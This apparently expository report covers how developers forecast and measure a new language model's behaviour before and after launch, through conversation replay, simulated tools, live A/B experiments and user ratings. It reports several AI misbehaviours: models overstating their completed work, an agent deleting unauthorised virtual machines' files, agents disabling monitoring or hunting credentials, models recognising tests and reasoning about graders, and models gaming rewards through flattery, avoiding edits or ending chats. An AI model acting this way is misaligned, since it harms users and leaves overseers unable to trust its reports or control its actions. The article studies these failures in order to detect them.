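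In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product. They have since fixed the problem.

That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software but can't stop users from changing what they ask. However, the result comes from four closely related models released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if a new version can manage someone's calendar for the first time, there are no old conversations of that kind to replay.

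For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. The finding suggests forecasting from the most recent conversations available. It also means that someone who simply compares the month before a launch with the month after could easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model.

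### A forecast published with a launch

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model's launch in July, includes simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol that use ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. To remove errors that affect both models equally, OpenAI replayed the same conversations through both and compared the two simulations, rather than comparing a simulation with real use.

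OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and harmful responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 30% fewer answers in which the model misrepresents how much of the work it has done, and 10% fewer that conceal uncertainty. The simulation contained no calculator hacking.

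OpenAI tested about 20 categories, accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each, and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the announced changes may be due to chance.

OpenAI also measured the environment error by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, which a developer can do before a launch. The median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the differences for forbidden content were small enough to be chance, but several of the differences for misaligned behaviour were not.

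OpenAI has not checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use. It says it had changed the simulation too much since making them for a fair comparison, and promises to make such checks a priority. The main advantage of this method over an ordinary benchmark is that its forecasts can be compared with outcomes. A developer that keeps improving its simulation could keep the comparison fair by also running the old version until it has data from real use.

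### New faults and rare ones

Replay can also reveal faults that no one thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. They call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common fault.

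An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of fault. The researchers assumed that the audit would notice any fault that occurred at least ten times. A fault with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would occur 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of samples. If the assumption is right, the audit is good evidence against new kinds of fault above roughly that rate.

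OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with 2.6 billion messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that could still occur almost 13,000 times a day. To look for rarer faults, Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified samples with a larger share of risky conversations.

### Agents and simulated tools

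Replay is harder when the model uses tools as well as writing text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes what the command would have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The simulator had a copy of the code from the time of the original task and could run many commands on it. It also had the original conversation, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

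To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra information, this judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In OpenAI's tests of later models with a newer judge, the figure fell to about 42%, so a stronger model can still find some differences.

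OpenAI has used this method to compare how often its models take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. In one real case, an employee had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted working files on those.

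For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from 54,218 employee coding tasks. The monitor flagged this kind of serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Milder flags fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

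The forecasts in the card's alignment section cover use by OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI describes them as a signal about internal risk rather than a measure of safety for customers. Its engineers probably give agents longer tasks and wider access than most people do, so the 53% may not apply to someone who asks Codex to repair a small website.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

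A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the test may overstate how well it will behave in use. Most written tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from real use or from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

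GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ChatGPT conversations (5.1% versus 5.4%). Many of the real conversations it misjudged were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. The figure ranged from 0.8% to 76% in the ordinary tests.

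The evidence is less clear for coding agents. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect a tendency to mention tests in any setting. But Astra may also have noticed that some tool results were artificial.

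OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Open remarks about testing are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but Astra could still have recognised some tests without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI considers the rate at which simulated runs passed as real, 42.6%, a better guide. However, that rate depends on what the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, could detect, and Astra may detect more.

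### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. To test what outside researchers could do, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from 1.75× with recent ChatGPT conversations to 2.44×. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

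Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether deception was intentional. When the researchers withheld this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which leaves out most of the bursts of automated requests that arrived later. Even so, about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The conversations were more than a year older than GPT-5.1, but the model's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay at a similar rate to real use, so old requests can reveal a fault in a new model.

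WildChat did much worse on six faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as promising to keep working in the background. Its raw errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other categories. Such ratios can become very large when a fault rarely appears in one of the samples, but this weakness is expected in a collection of short chats.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat requests to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Both methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely be measuring ordinary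 faults, such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a second judge changed the order very little, but that judge was also from OpenAI and could have had the same bias.

### Test sets made from past conversations

A developer can also keep a chosen set of real conversations as a fixed test. This takes fewer resources than a new replay of general traffic, and the developer can reuse the same conversations to test several models. But how the developer picks them affects how large an improvement appears.

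OpenAI's difficult prompts are one such set. Another consists of ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. On these, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on both measures.

A test set made only of the old model's failures can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose the old and new models each fail on 5% of requests, but on different ones. On this set, the old model fails every time and the new one never does, although the overall failure rate for users would be unchanged. The set leaves out the requests that the new model handles worse than the old one. The comparison is fairer when the failures come from a model older than both.

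These sets of difficult prompts don't give rates for everyday use either, as OpenAI warns. For GPT-5.4, none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime produced an unsafe answer, and the estimate based on them was 0.7 violations per 100,000 answers. The simulation had forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

CursorBench, Cursor's coding benchmark, instead draws its tasks from requests that succeeded. Cursor finds them by tracing code that programmers committed, meaning saved to a project, back to the requests behind it, and refreshes the set over time. This method excludes requests that led to no usable code, so the benchmark may underrepresent the jobs at which earlier agents failed, where a better model could help most. Cursor reports that the results agree with its measurements of live use, but it sells coding tools and so has an interest in the outcome.

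### The user who cannot answer back

The main limit of replay is that the recorded user can't react to the new answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a job application and the new model replies, "Which job is it for?" The replay ends there, so the grader has to judge whether the question was useful or a needless delay without seeing how the user would have reacted.

Keeping the user's later messages would not help, because they respond to an answer that the new model didn't give. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. Extra turns may add little for faults that a grader can see in a single answer, but other problems, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on the model, build up over a long conversation. The forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the real rate, although an error in the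 simulated environment could also explain the gap.

The old model's answers also affect which requests get replayed. Suppose 100 people each ask a question. The old model satisfies 60 of them, and the other 40 send a follow-up, which makes 140 requests to replay. The new model gets 80% of first questions right and 50% of follow-ups, so it succeeds on 100 of the 140, or 71%. In real use, only 20 people would have needed a follow-up, and the new model would have succeeded on 90 of 120 requests, or 75%. The replay understates its success rate because it includes follow-ups to mistakes that the new model would not have made.

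Developers can have a language model play the user, so that the user's messages respond to the new model's answers. OpenAI does this in tests of long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It designs the simulated users to draw out bad answers, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

The two methods gave very different estimates of how much the same upgrade helped. With simulated users, the share of unsafe messages in conversations about mental health fell by 95%, from 18.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replay of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast a drop of roughly 40% in harmful mental health responses. The tests may define a bad answer slightly differently, and the new model may have improved most on the kind of pressure that the simulated users apply. The 40% figure is the better starting point for estimating what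 ordinary users would notice, because it is based on messages that real people wrote.

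## Live experiments that give users different versions

In a live experiment, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. The two groups therefore start out asking for much the same things, and outside events such as school holidays affect both in the same way. The users can also react to the new answers, unlike the recorded users in a replay.

Comparing the weeks before and after a change can't, on its own, separate the effects of that change from those of others made in the same period. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a 54-day live study of a design tool, during which the tool switched to a newer model. The switch affected the measures far more than the feature being tested did. Without a control group running at the same time, researchers could have attributed the effects of the switch to the feature.

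### Shadow running and the first small group

Companies usually test a new version on live requests before its answers reach many people. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* (2023) describes a shadow experiment, in which both versions answer each request but the user sees only the old version's answer. Because both versions get identical requests, even small differences in cost, speed or the rate of blocked answers show up quickly. A shadow experiment can't measure how users react to the new version's answers. It also suits chat better than agents, because two versions of an agent can't both carry out an action such as booking the same flight.

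Next, a small group gets the new version. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends starting with staff or beta testers, then moving to 1%, 5% and 10% of ordinary users. Akinci and Chiu's *Experimentation in Generative AI* says a first stage may have only a few thousand samples, enough to check that a feature works but not to decide whether to ship it. By the rule of three, if 3,000 answers produce no crashes, the crash rate is likely below about 0.1%, but that sample is too small to measure a one-point change in quality reliably.

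### Who gets which version, and what to measure

The company should normally keep each user on one version. If the version changed from message to message, the new model would have to continue conversations that the old one had begun, and a complaint in the fourth message could be about either model. Some outcomes, such as whether someone comes back the next week, also can't be tied to a single answer.

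Assigning individual users to different versions can cause problems. On the web, someone who clears their cookies may return as a new user and be assigned to the other group. One colleague's version can affect others who share the same documents, and some employers insist that all staff get the same product. The company running the experiment may then have to randomise whole teams or businesses, which leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

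Before the experiment starts, the company chooses a main measure that the new version should improve and guardrail measures that it must not make much worse. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives an example from secret scanning, a service that looks for passwords and keys left in code by mistake. The main aim was to reduce false alarms. One guardrail limited how many more real secrets the system could miss, and others covered speed, cost and reliability. On stored data, the system removed 95% of false alarms and stayed within the limit on missed secrets. GitHub took this as a reason to start a live experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in use.

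Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to keep guardrails (secondary measures such as crash rates or the share of users who stay) from getting worse. This figure covers Spotify's experiments in general, not just those on language models.

A faulty control group can hide even a large harm. In a Microsoft News experiment, a configuration error removed the search box for both groups. Users in both were much less satisfied, so comparing the groups showed no difference. Microsoft found the problem only by comparing these users with people outside the experiment.

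Comparing group sizes is another useful check. If a company splits users evenly at random and ends up with 7,400 in one group and 7,000 in the other, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. The smaller group's version may be crashing before it records anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new chat model gives more answers that people can use straight away. Its main measure is the correction rate, the share of answers after which the user corrects the model or repeats the request. The old model's rate is 10%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%.

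The sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates gives about 13,500 answers per version. At 20 answers per user per week, that is only 675 users. But the formula assumes independent answers, and one person may correct everything while another corrects nothing. The company therefore has to multiply the number of answers by the design effect:

D = 1 + [m(1 + v²) − 1] × ρ

Here m is the average number of answers per user, v is the standard deviation of that number divided by m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. If ρ is 0.1 and everyone gets exactly 20 answers, D is 2.9 and the company needs about 2,000 users per version. Real use is more uneven. If the standard deviation is twice the average, D is 10.9 and the company needs about 7,400 users per version.

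Data from before the experiment can reduce the number of users needed by accounting for existing differences between them. If users' correction rates before and during the experiment have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance (0.5²), so about 5,500 users per version are enough.

Suppose the company tests each version on 7,400 users, and the correction rate falls by exactly one point. People who write in Tamil make up 2% of users and 2% of traffic, and their correction rate rises from 10% to 15%. Everyone else's falls by 1.12 points, so the average change is 0.98 × (−1.12) + 0.02 × 5 = −1.0. If the Tamil writers' rate had fallen as much as everyone else's, the average would have fallen by 1.12 points. That difference of 0.12 points is well within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the company couldn't detect the loss from the average.

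Looking at Tamil speakers separately helps, but each version has only about 150 of them, so the chance of detecting their five-point loss is about 42%. If the company checks 50 groups of this size and uses a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, the chance drops to about 6%. The company would need about 40,000 users per version to raise that to 80%. An experiment that is large enough to answer its main question can therefore be much too small to show that no group got worse.

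The same problem can hide a benefit. When Microsoft first tested weather forecasts in its Bing search engine, it found no clear effect because few users in the experiment had searched for the weather. The solution was to record which users in the control group would have seen a forecast and compare only the affected users in each group. With the numbers above, a five-point change for 2% of users is a 0.1-point change overall, which would take about 770,000 users per version to detect. If the company can identify that 2% in both groups and compare only them, it needs about 19,000 users per version, including those it leaves out of the comparison.

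### When to stop

A team that checks the results every day may be tempted to stop as soon as the new version is clearly ahead. This is called peeking, and it produces false wins. An ordinary test has a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, but ten evenly spaced checks raise that risk to about 19%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the risk approaches 100% if the team can keep checking forever.

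The simplest stopping rule is to fix the end date in advance. A team can also use statistics that stay valid no matter how often it checks the results, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation with no real effect and a check after every 10 respondents. Such a method kept false positives below 5%, while the ordinary test went far above that rate. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues describe how Adobe built this kind of method into its commercial testing service in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023).

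With one standard version of the method for checking results at any time, the interval around the result is at best about 1.5 times as wide as usual, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many users. Stopping early on weaker evidence is still reasonable if the new version seems harmful, since a false alarm then causes only a delay.

Testing many candidate models also produces false wins, just as testing many categories of request produces false alarms. In the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty models for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, and found none good enough to replace the one in use. When a candidate comes out ahead, repeating the experiment guards against a lucky result.

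### Effects that fade or grow

The effect measured in the first week of an experiment can differ from the effect over the following year. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) distinguishes the novelty effect, where people use something more because it is new, from the primacy effect, where the benefit appears only once they have got used to it. Either could happen with a new model, since people may experiment with it for only a few days, or take weeks to discover that they can give it a whole spreadsheet.

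A steady trend in the daily results is one warning sign of a novelty effect, though an experiment that starts at the weekend can produce a similar pattern. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) suggests a better measurement, giving part of the treatment group the new version later than the rest and comparing the two parts on the same days. If users who have just received the new version use the product 3% more than the control group, and those who have had it longer use it only 0.5% more, the novelty effect is the difference of 2.5 percentage points. The paper reports that, in most of the cases it found, the experimenters had not expected a novelty effect.

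To measure effects that take longer to appear, a company can launch the new version but keep a small group of users on the old one for several months. This is awkward with language models because the company has to keep paying to run the old model and may release another new one before the comparison is finished. If everyone else is switched to that model, the comparison will measure the combined effect of two upgrades.

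### When speed, cost and tasks change too

A new model is often faster or slower than the old one, and users react to its speed as well as its output. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) reports that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters with a new code-completion model, which also reduced the delay by 35%. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update to Cursor's coding model increased the number of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and cut the delay by 10.3%. Because both models were also faster, neither result shows how much of the gain came from better code.

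This may not matter to a customer, because speed is part of the product. To isolate quality, a company could add a third group that gets the new model with an artificial delay. How much speed matters depends on the task. Akinci and Chiu note that programmers want an instant answer when they rename something, but will wait for a careful review of their code. Their team tried a lighter, faster model in a live experiment on short code explanations, but they give no effect sizes.

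Price causes a similar problem. If a cheaper model comes with a higher usage limit, people may send more messages even if the answers are no better.

Users may also give a better model harder work. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) reports that tasks in CursorBench roughly doubled in size between its first and third versions, as developers brought agents more complex jobs. Suppose the old model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and its users bring only easy tasks. The new model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, but 30% of the tasks its users bring are hard. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%, 5.5 points below the old model's, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

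Random assignment doesn't keep the mix of requests the same for both versions, because the new model changes what users ask for. Comparing only each user's first request after assignment avoids most of this problem, if users don't know which version they have. A shadow run avoids it entirely, since both models get the same requests. Counting the tasks each person completes also helps, because the count includes hard tasks that users of the old model never tried.

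### Choosing a measure that means something

GitHub's live tests of its next-edit feature show how much the results depend on the measure. Each row compares a release with the version in use at the time. The last column is calculated from the shown and acceptance rates, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions overall |
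|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The November release has the highest acceptance rate but slightly fewer accepted suggestions than the model it replaced. Neither measure is enough to show which model is better. Programmers had complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub made the May model offer them less often, and getting the same number of useful edits with fewer interruptions is an improvement. But a company could also raise its acceptance rate just by withholding difficult suggestions. GitHub says that optimising its original completion model for acceptance risked favouring short, simple suggestions.

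Measures of time spent are even riskier. Someone may send six messages because the conversation is useful or because the first five answers were wrong. In a study at Meta, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) warn that engagement is not the same as users' welfare and that optimising for it can reward needlessly long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users had looked good in its live test.

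The measure becomes less trustworthy if the company also trains the model on it. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions, with a penalty for bad edits. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could avoid the penalty by not writing code. They noticed because they also tracked how often it made edits, and they changed the reward.

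### Cursor's search experiment

Cursor has published one of the few direct comparisons between a gain measured offline and one measured in live use. The experiment kept the model the same and compared its agent with and without semantic search. Semantic search finds code by meaning, so a request for "where users log in" can find a file that never uses those words. Without it, the agent had to rely on grep and similar tools, which match text patterns.

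*Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, 2025) reports that semantic search made agents 12.5% more accurate on average at answering questions about a codebase in an offline test. In a live experiment, it increased the share of the agent's code that users kept by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Users without semantic search sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups.

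Heule and colleagues attribute the smaller live effect to requests that need no search. This is probably part of the reason, since the effect was larger in big codebases. But the two tests also measured different things. The offline test measured correct answers to questions, while the live one measured whether programmers kept the code, and they may keep mediocre code or delete good code because their plans changed. The post gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 0.3% figure is.

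The result did not last. By July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor had removed semantic search from the list of its agent's capabilities. In a forum thread started by Alphayellowcat, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor staff explained that newer models had become so good at using grep that semantic search no longer helped in a meaningful way. One user objected that grep still needs a word to start from. Cursor replied that agents in its tests coped by trying several words at once, but it gave no figures. A live experiment measures how a feature affects the system at the time, and a better model can later make that feature redundant.

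### Whether offline scores predict live results

Live experiments are slow, and a company can run only so many at once. Spotify therefore scores candidates offline first and runs live tests only on those that pass. About 12% of its A/B tests produce a positive result that it ships, while it learns something from 64%, such as that an idea does not work.

Filtering candidates offline also makes wins in live tests more trustworthy. Suppose 12% of candidates are real improvements, and a live test detects 80% of those but wrongly shows a win for 2.5% of the rest. Nearly one apparent win in five is then false. If an offline filter raises the share of real improvements to 40%, fewer than one in 20 is false. This works only if real improvements tend to score higher offline than other candidates.

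Li and colleagues tested ways to forecast the results of live experiments on Meta's assistant. They trained a classifier to estimate, from an answer, how likely the user was to return within six hours. Each candidate version answered the same 4,832 stored prompts, and the researchers used the difference in average classifier score to forecast the change in engagement over a seven-day live experiment. A second, calibrated forecast combined this score with three other features, using a formula fitted to earlier experiments. One feature was whether the candidate's capability tier was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the model it was tested against.

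They then applied both forecasts to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The table shows how many comparisons had a clear change in the live experiment, and how often each forecast predicted the right direction or the opposite one.

| Models compared | Comparisons | Clear live change | Raw score: right / backwards | Calibrated: right / backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier | 78 | 33 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 |
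| Different tiers | 35 | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 |
| All | 113 | 68 | 24 / 31 | 58 / 0 |

The raw score worked moderately well for comparing models in the same tier, but it almost always ranked models from different tiers in the wrong order. In an earlier batch, it was wrong in all 22 cross-tier comparisons. Launching a much more capable model involves a cross-tier comparison, so an offline score that has worked well for small adjustments may fail at a major launch.

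Calibration fixed the problem more by using what past live experiments had shown about tiers than by using the candidates' answers. In the earlier batch, a version that predicted the direction from the tier alone did almost as well across tiers. A company without those past experiments could not have made this correction. Many of the 113 comparisons also share a control group, so they provide much less independent evidence than 113 separate experiments would.

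Other evidence from Meta is more favourable to offline scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared ten model versions on a score that predicts how often users will give an answer a heart. The score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Predicting hearts is a narrower task than predicting whether people return, and the paper warns that not all signals can be predicted this well.

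Offline tests can also miss a gain. In *SkillChain* (2026), a language model grading a shopping assistant's answers to one group of open-ended requests detected almost no improvement, but human judges strongly preferred the new version.

A better-known case concerns Qodo, a company that makes code review software. Spotify writes that Qodo's tests showed no improvement from Claude Opus 4.5, although the model had become much better at longer tasks, and that a controlled experiment would have revealed the gain. The story comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), which says that Qodo was at first unimpressed because its tests gave the model a single attempt at each coding problem. Qodo then built a new offline test in which the model works as an agent, and this gave a much clearer picture of the progress. The case is good evidence that an offline test can understate a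 gain, but Qodo corrected the mistake with a better offline test, not a live experiment. Anthropic, which sells the model, gives no scores from either test.

### What live experiments miss

Real effects in live experiments can be very small. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a video service. Explanations written by a language model led to a 0.3% increase in sessions where people found something to watch. If half of all sessions had succeeded before, detecting that change would take about 1.7 million independent sessions per version. Few companies that build products on someone else's model have that much traffic.

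Rare harms are even harder to measure. To detect a rise from one to two harmful answers per million, a company needs about 24 million answers per version. If each user gets 20 answers a week, that means at least 1.2 million users per version for a week. The largest services have enough users, but they would also need a grader that raises almost no false alarms. During the experiment, about 24 more people would get a harmful answer than if everyone had kept the old version.

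Users do not react to errors they do not notice. If the new model states wrong tax deadlines more confidently than the old one, users may even correct it less often.

Outsiders see only what companies choose to publish, and companies have more reason to write about a successful launch than about a model that users liked less. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* shows its correlation in a chart with the numbers removed, Li and colleagues withhold most of their formula, and GitHub gives percentage changes without margins of error. None of these accounts reports how much users gained when a named general-purpose chat model replaced its predecessor. But a business that buys such a model through the API can run its own experiment by giving half of its customers the new version and the other half the old one.

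## Ratings, votes and behaviour: what user feedback measures

Live experiments rely heavily on users' reactions, and companies collect the same reactions from users outside the experiments. Explicit feedback is a rating or report that someone chooses to give. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, correcting the model, asking for another answer or leaving. Public ranking sites also collect votes between two answers to the same request.

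### Ratings and the people who give them

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. In Meta's assistant, users can also hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of these reactions, reports that about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often give one as they end a conversation. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula may never give a heart, even when the answer is very good.

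People who rate answers may also be happier or unhappier than those who don't. Suppose 70% of ratings are positive and unhappy users are five times as likely to rate as happy ones. If s is the share of answers that satisfied the user, the approval rate is

A = s / [s + 5(1 − s)]

Suppose 70% of ratings are positive. The share of users who are satisfied would be 92% if unhappy users were five times as likely to rate as happy users, but only 32% if happy users were five times as likely to rate. A company therefore can't infer much about satisfaction from a 70% approval rate unless it knows who rates.

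Comparing two versions helps only if the same sort of people rate both. Suppose unhappy users remain five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and a new model raises satisfaction from 92% to 94%. Approval among those who rate then rises from 70% to 76%, about three times the real gain. If the model launches with an unpopular new layout that makes unhappy users eight times as likely to rate, approval falls to 66% even though satisfaction rose. Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't solve this, because the version someone gets can affect whether they rate. A company can estimate the bias by asking a random sample of users for ratings, though some of them will ignore the question.

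### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These correlations may not be causal, because cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often.

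The researchers trained a classifier to predict hearts and used its score as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live experiment with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on the hearts reward raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, or about 280 more hearts per million answers. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may send many, so the true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

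Alongside these gains, the model's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one, and its safety score also fell. Answers became more cheerful, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the large weight. In the training data, messages with that word were twice as likely as others to have a heart, because people give hearts when they are leaving. The model had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user had only said "ok".

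Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The 28% is good evidence that people enjoyed the model's new personality, but it doesn't show that they got more help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake in a product with 500 million weekly users. Its GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

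A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, it loses by 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more likely.

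The update's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the live experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had reacted well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

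As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the old version four days after the rollout started.

The live experiment probably measured users' immediate reactions correctly, but it was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery because it counted the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had trained the model to earn. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than so few testers would normally get.

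OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added flattery tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over testers' concerns even when live results look good. It also promised to publish the known limitations of smaller updates. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and has not said how much of the flattery came from the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases.

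An answer people like may not serve them well. Suppose someone asks whether to put their pension into a friend's restaurant. An encouraging answer may get a thumbs-up that evening, even if the restaurant fails years later. If they ask for a birthday poem, whether they like it is most of what matters. Ratings are therefore most useful for matters of taste and for faults that users notice at once, and much less useful for advice or for facts that users can't check. Measuring satisfaction later helps only if users have found out by then how things went.

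### What people do after an answer

Companies can get feedback from the behaviour of people who never press a rating button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses five categories for the feedback in users' messages: praising the answer, rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something missing.

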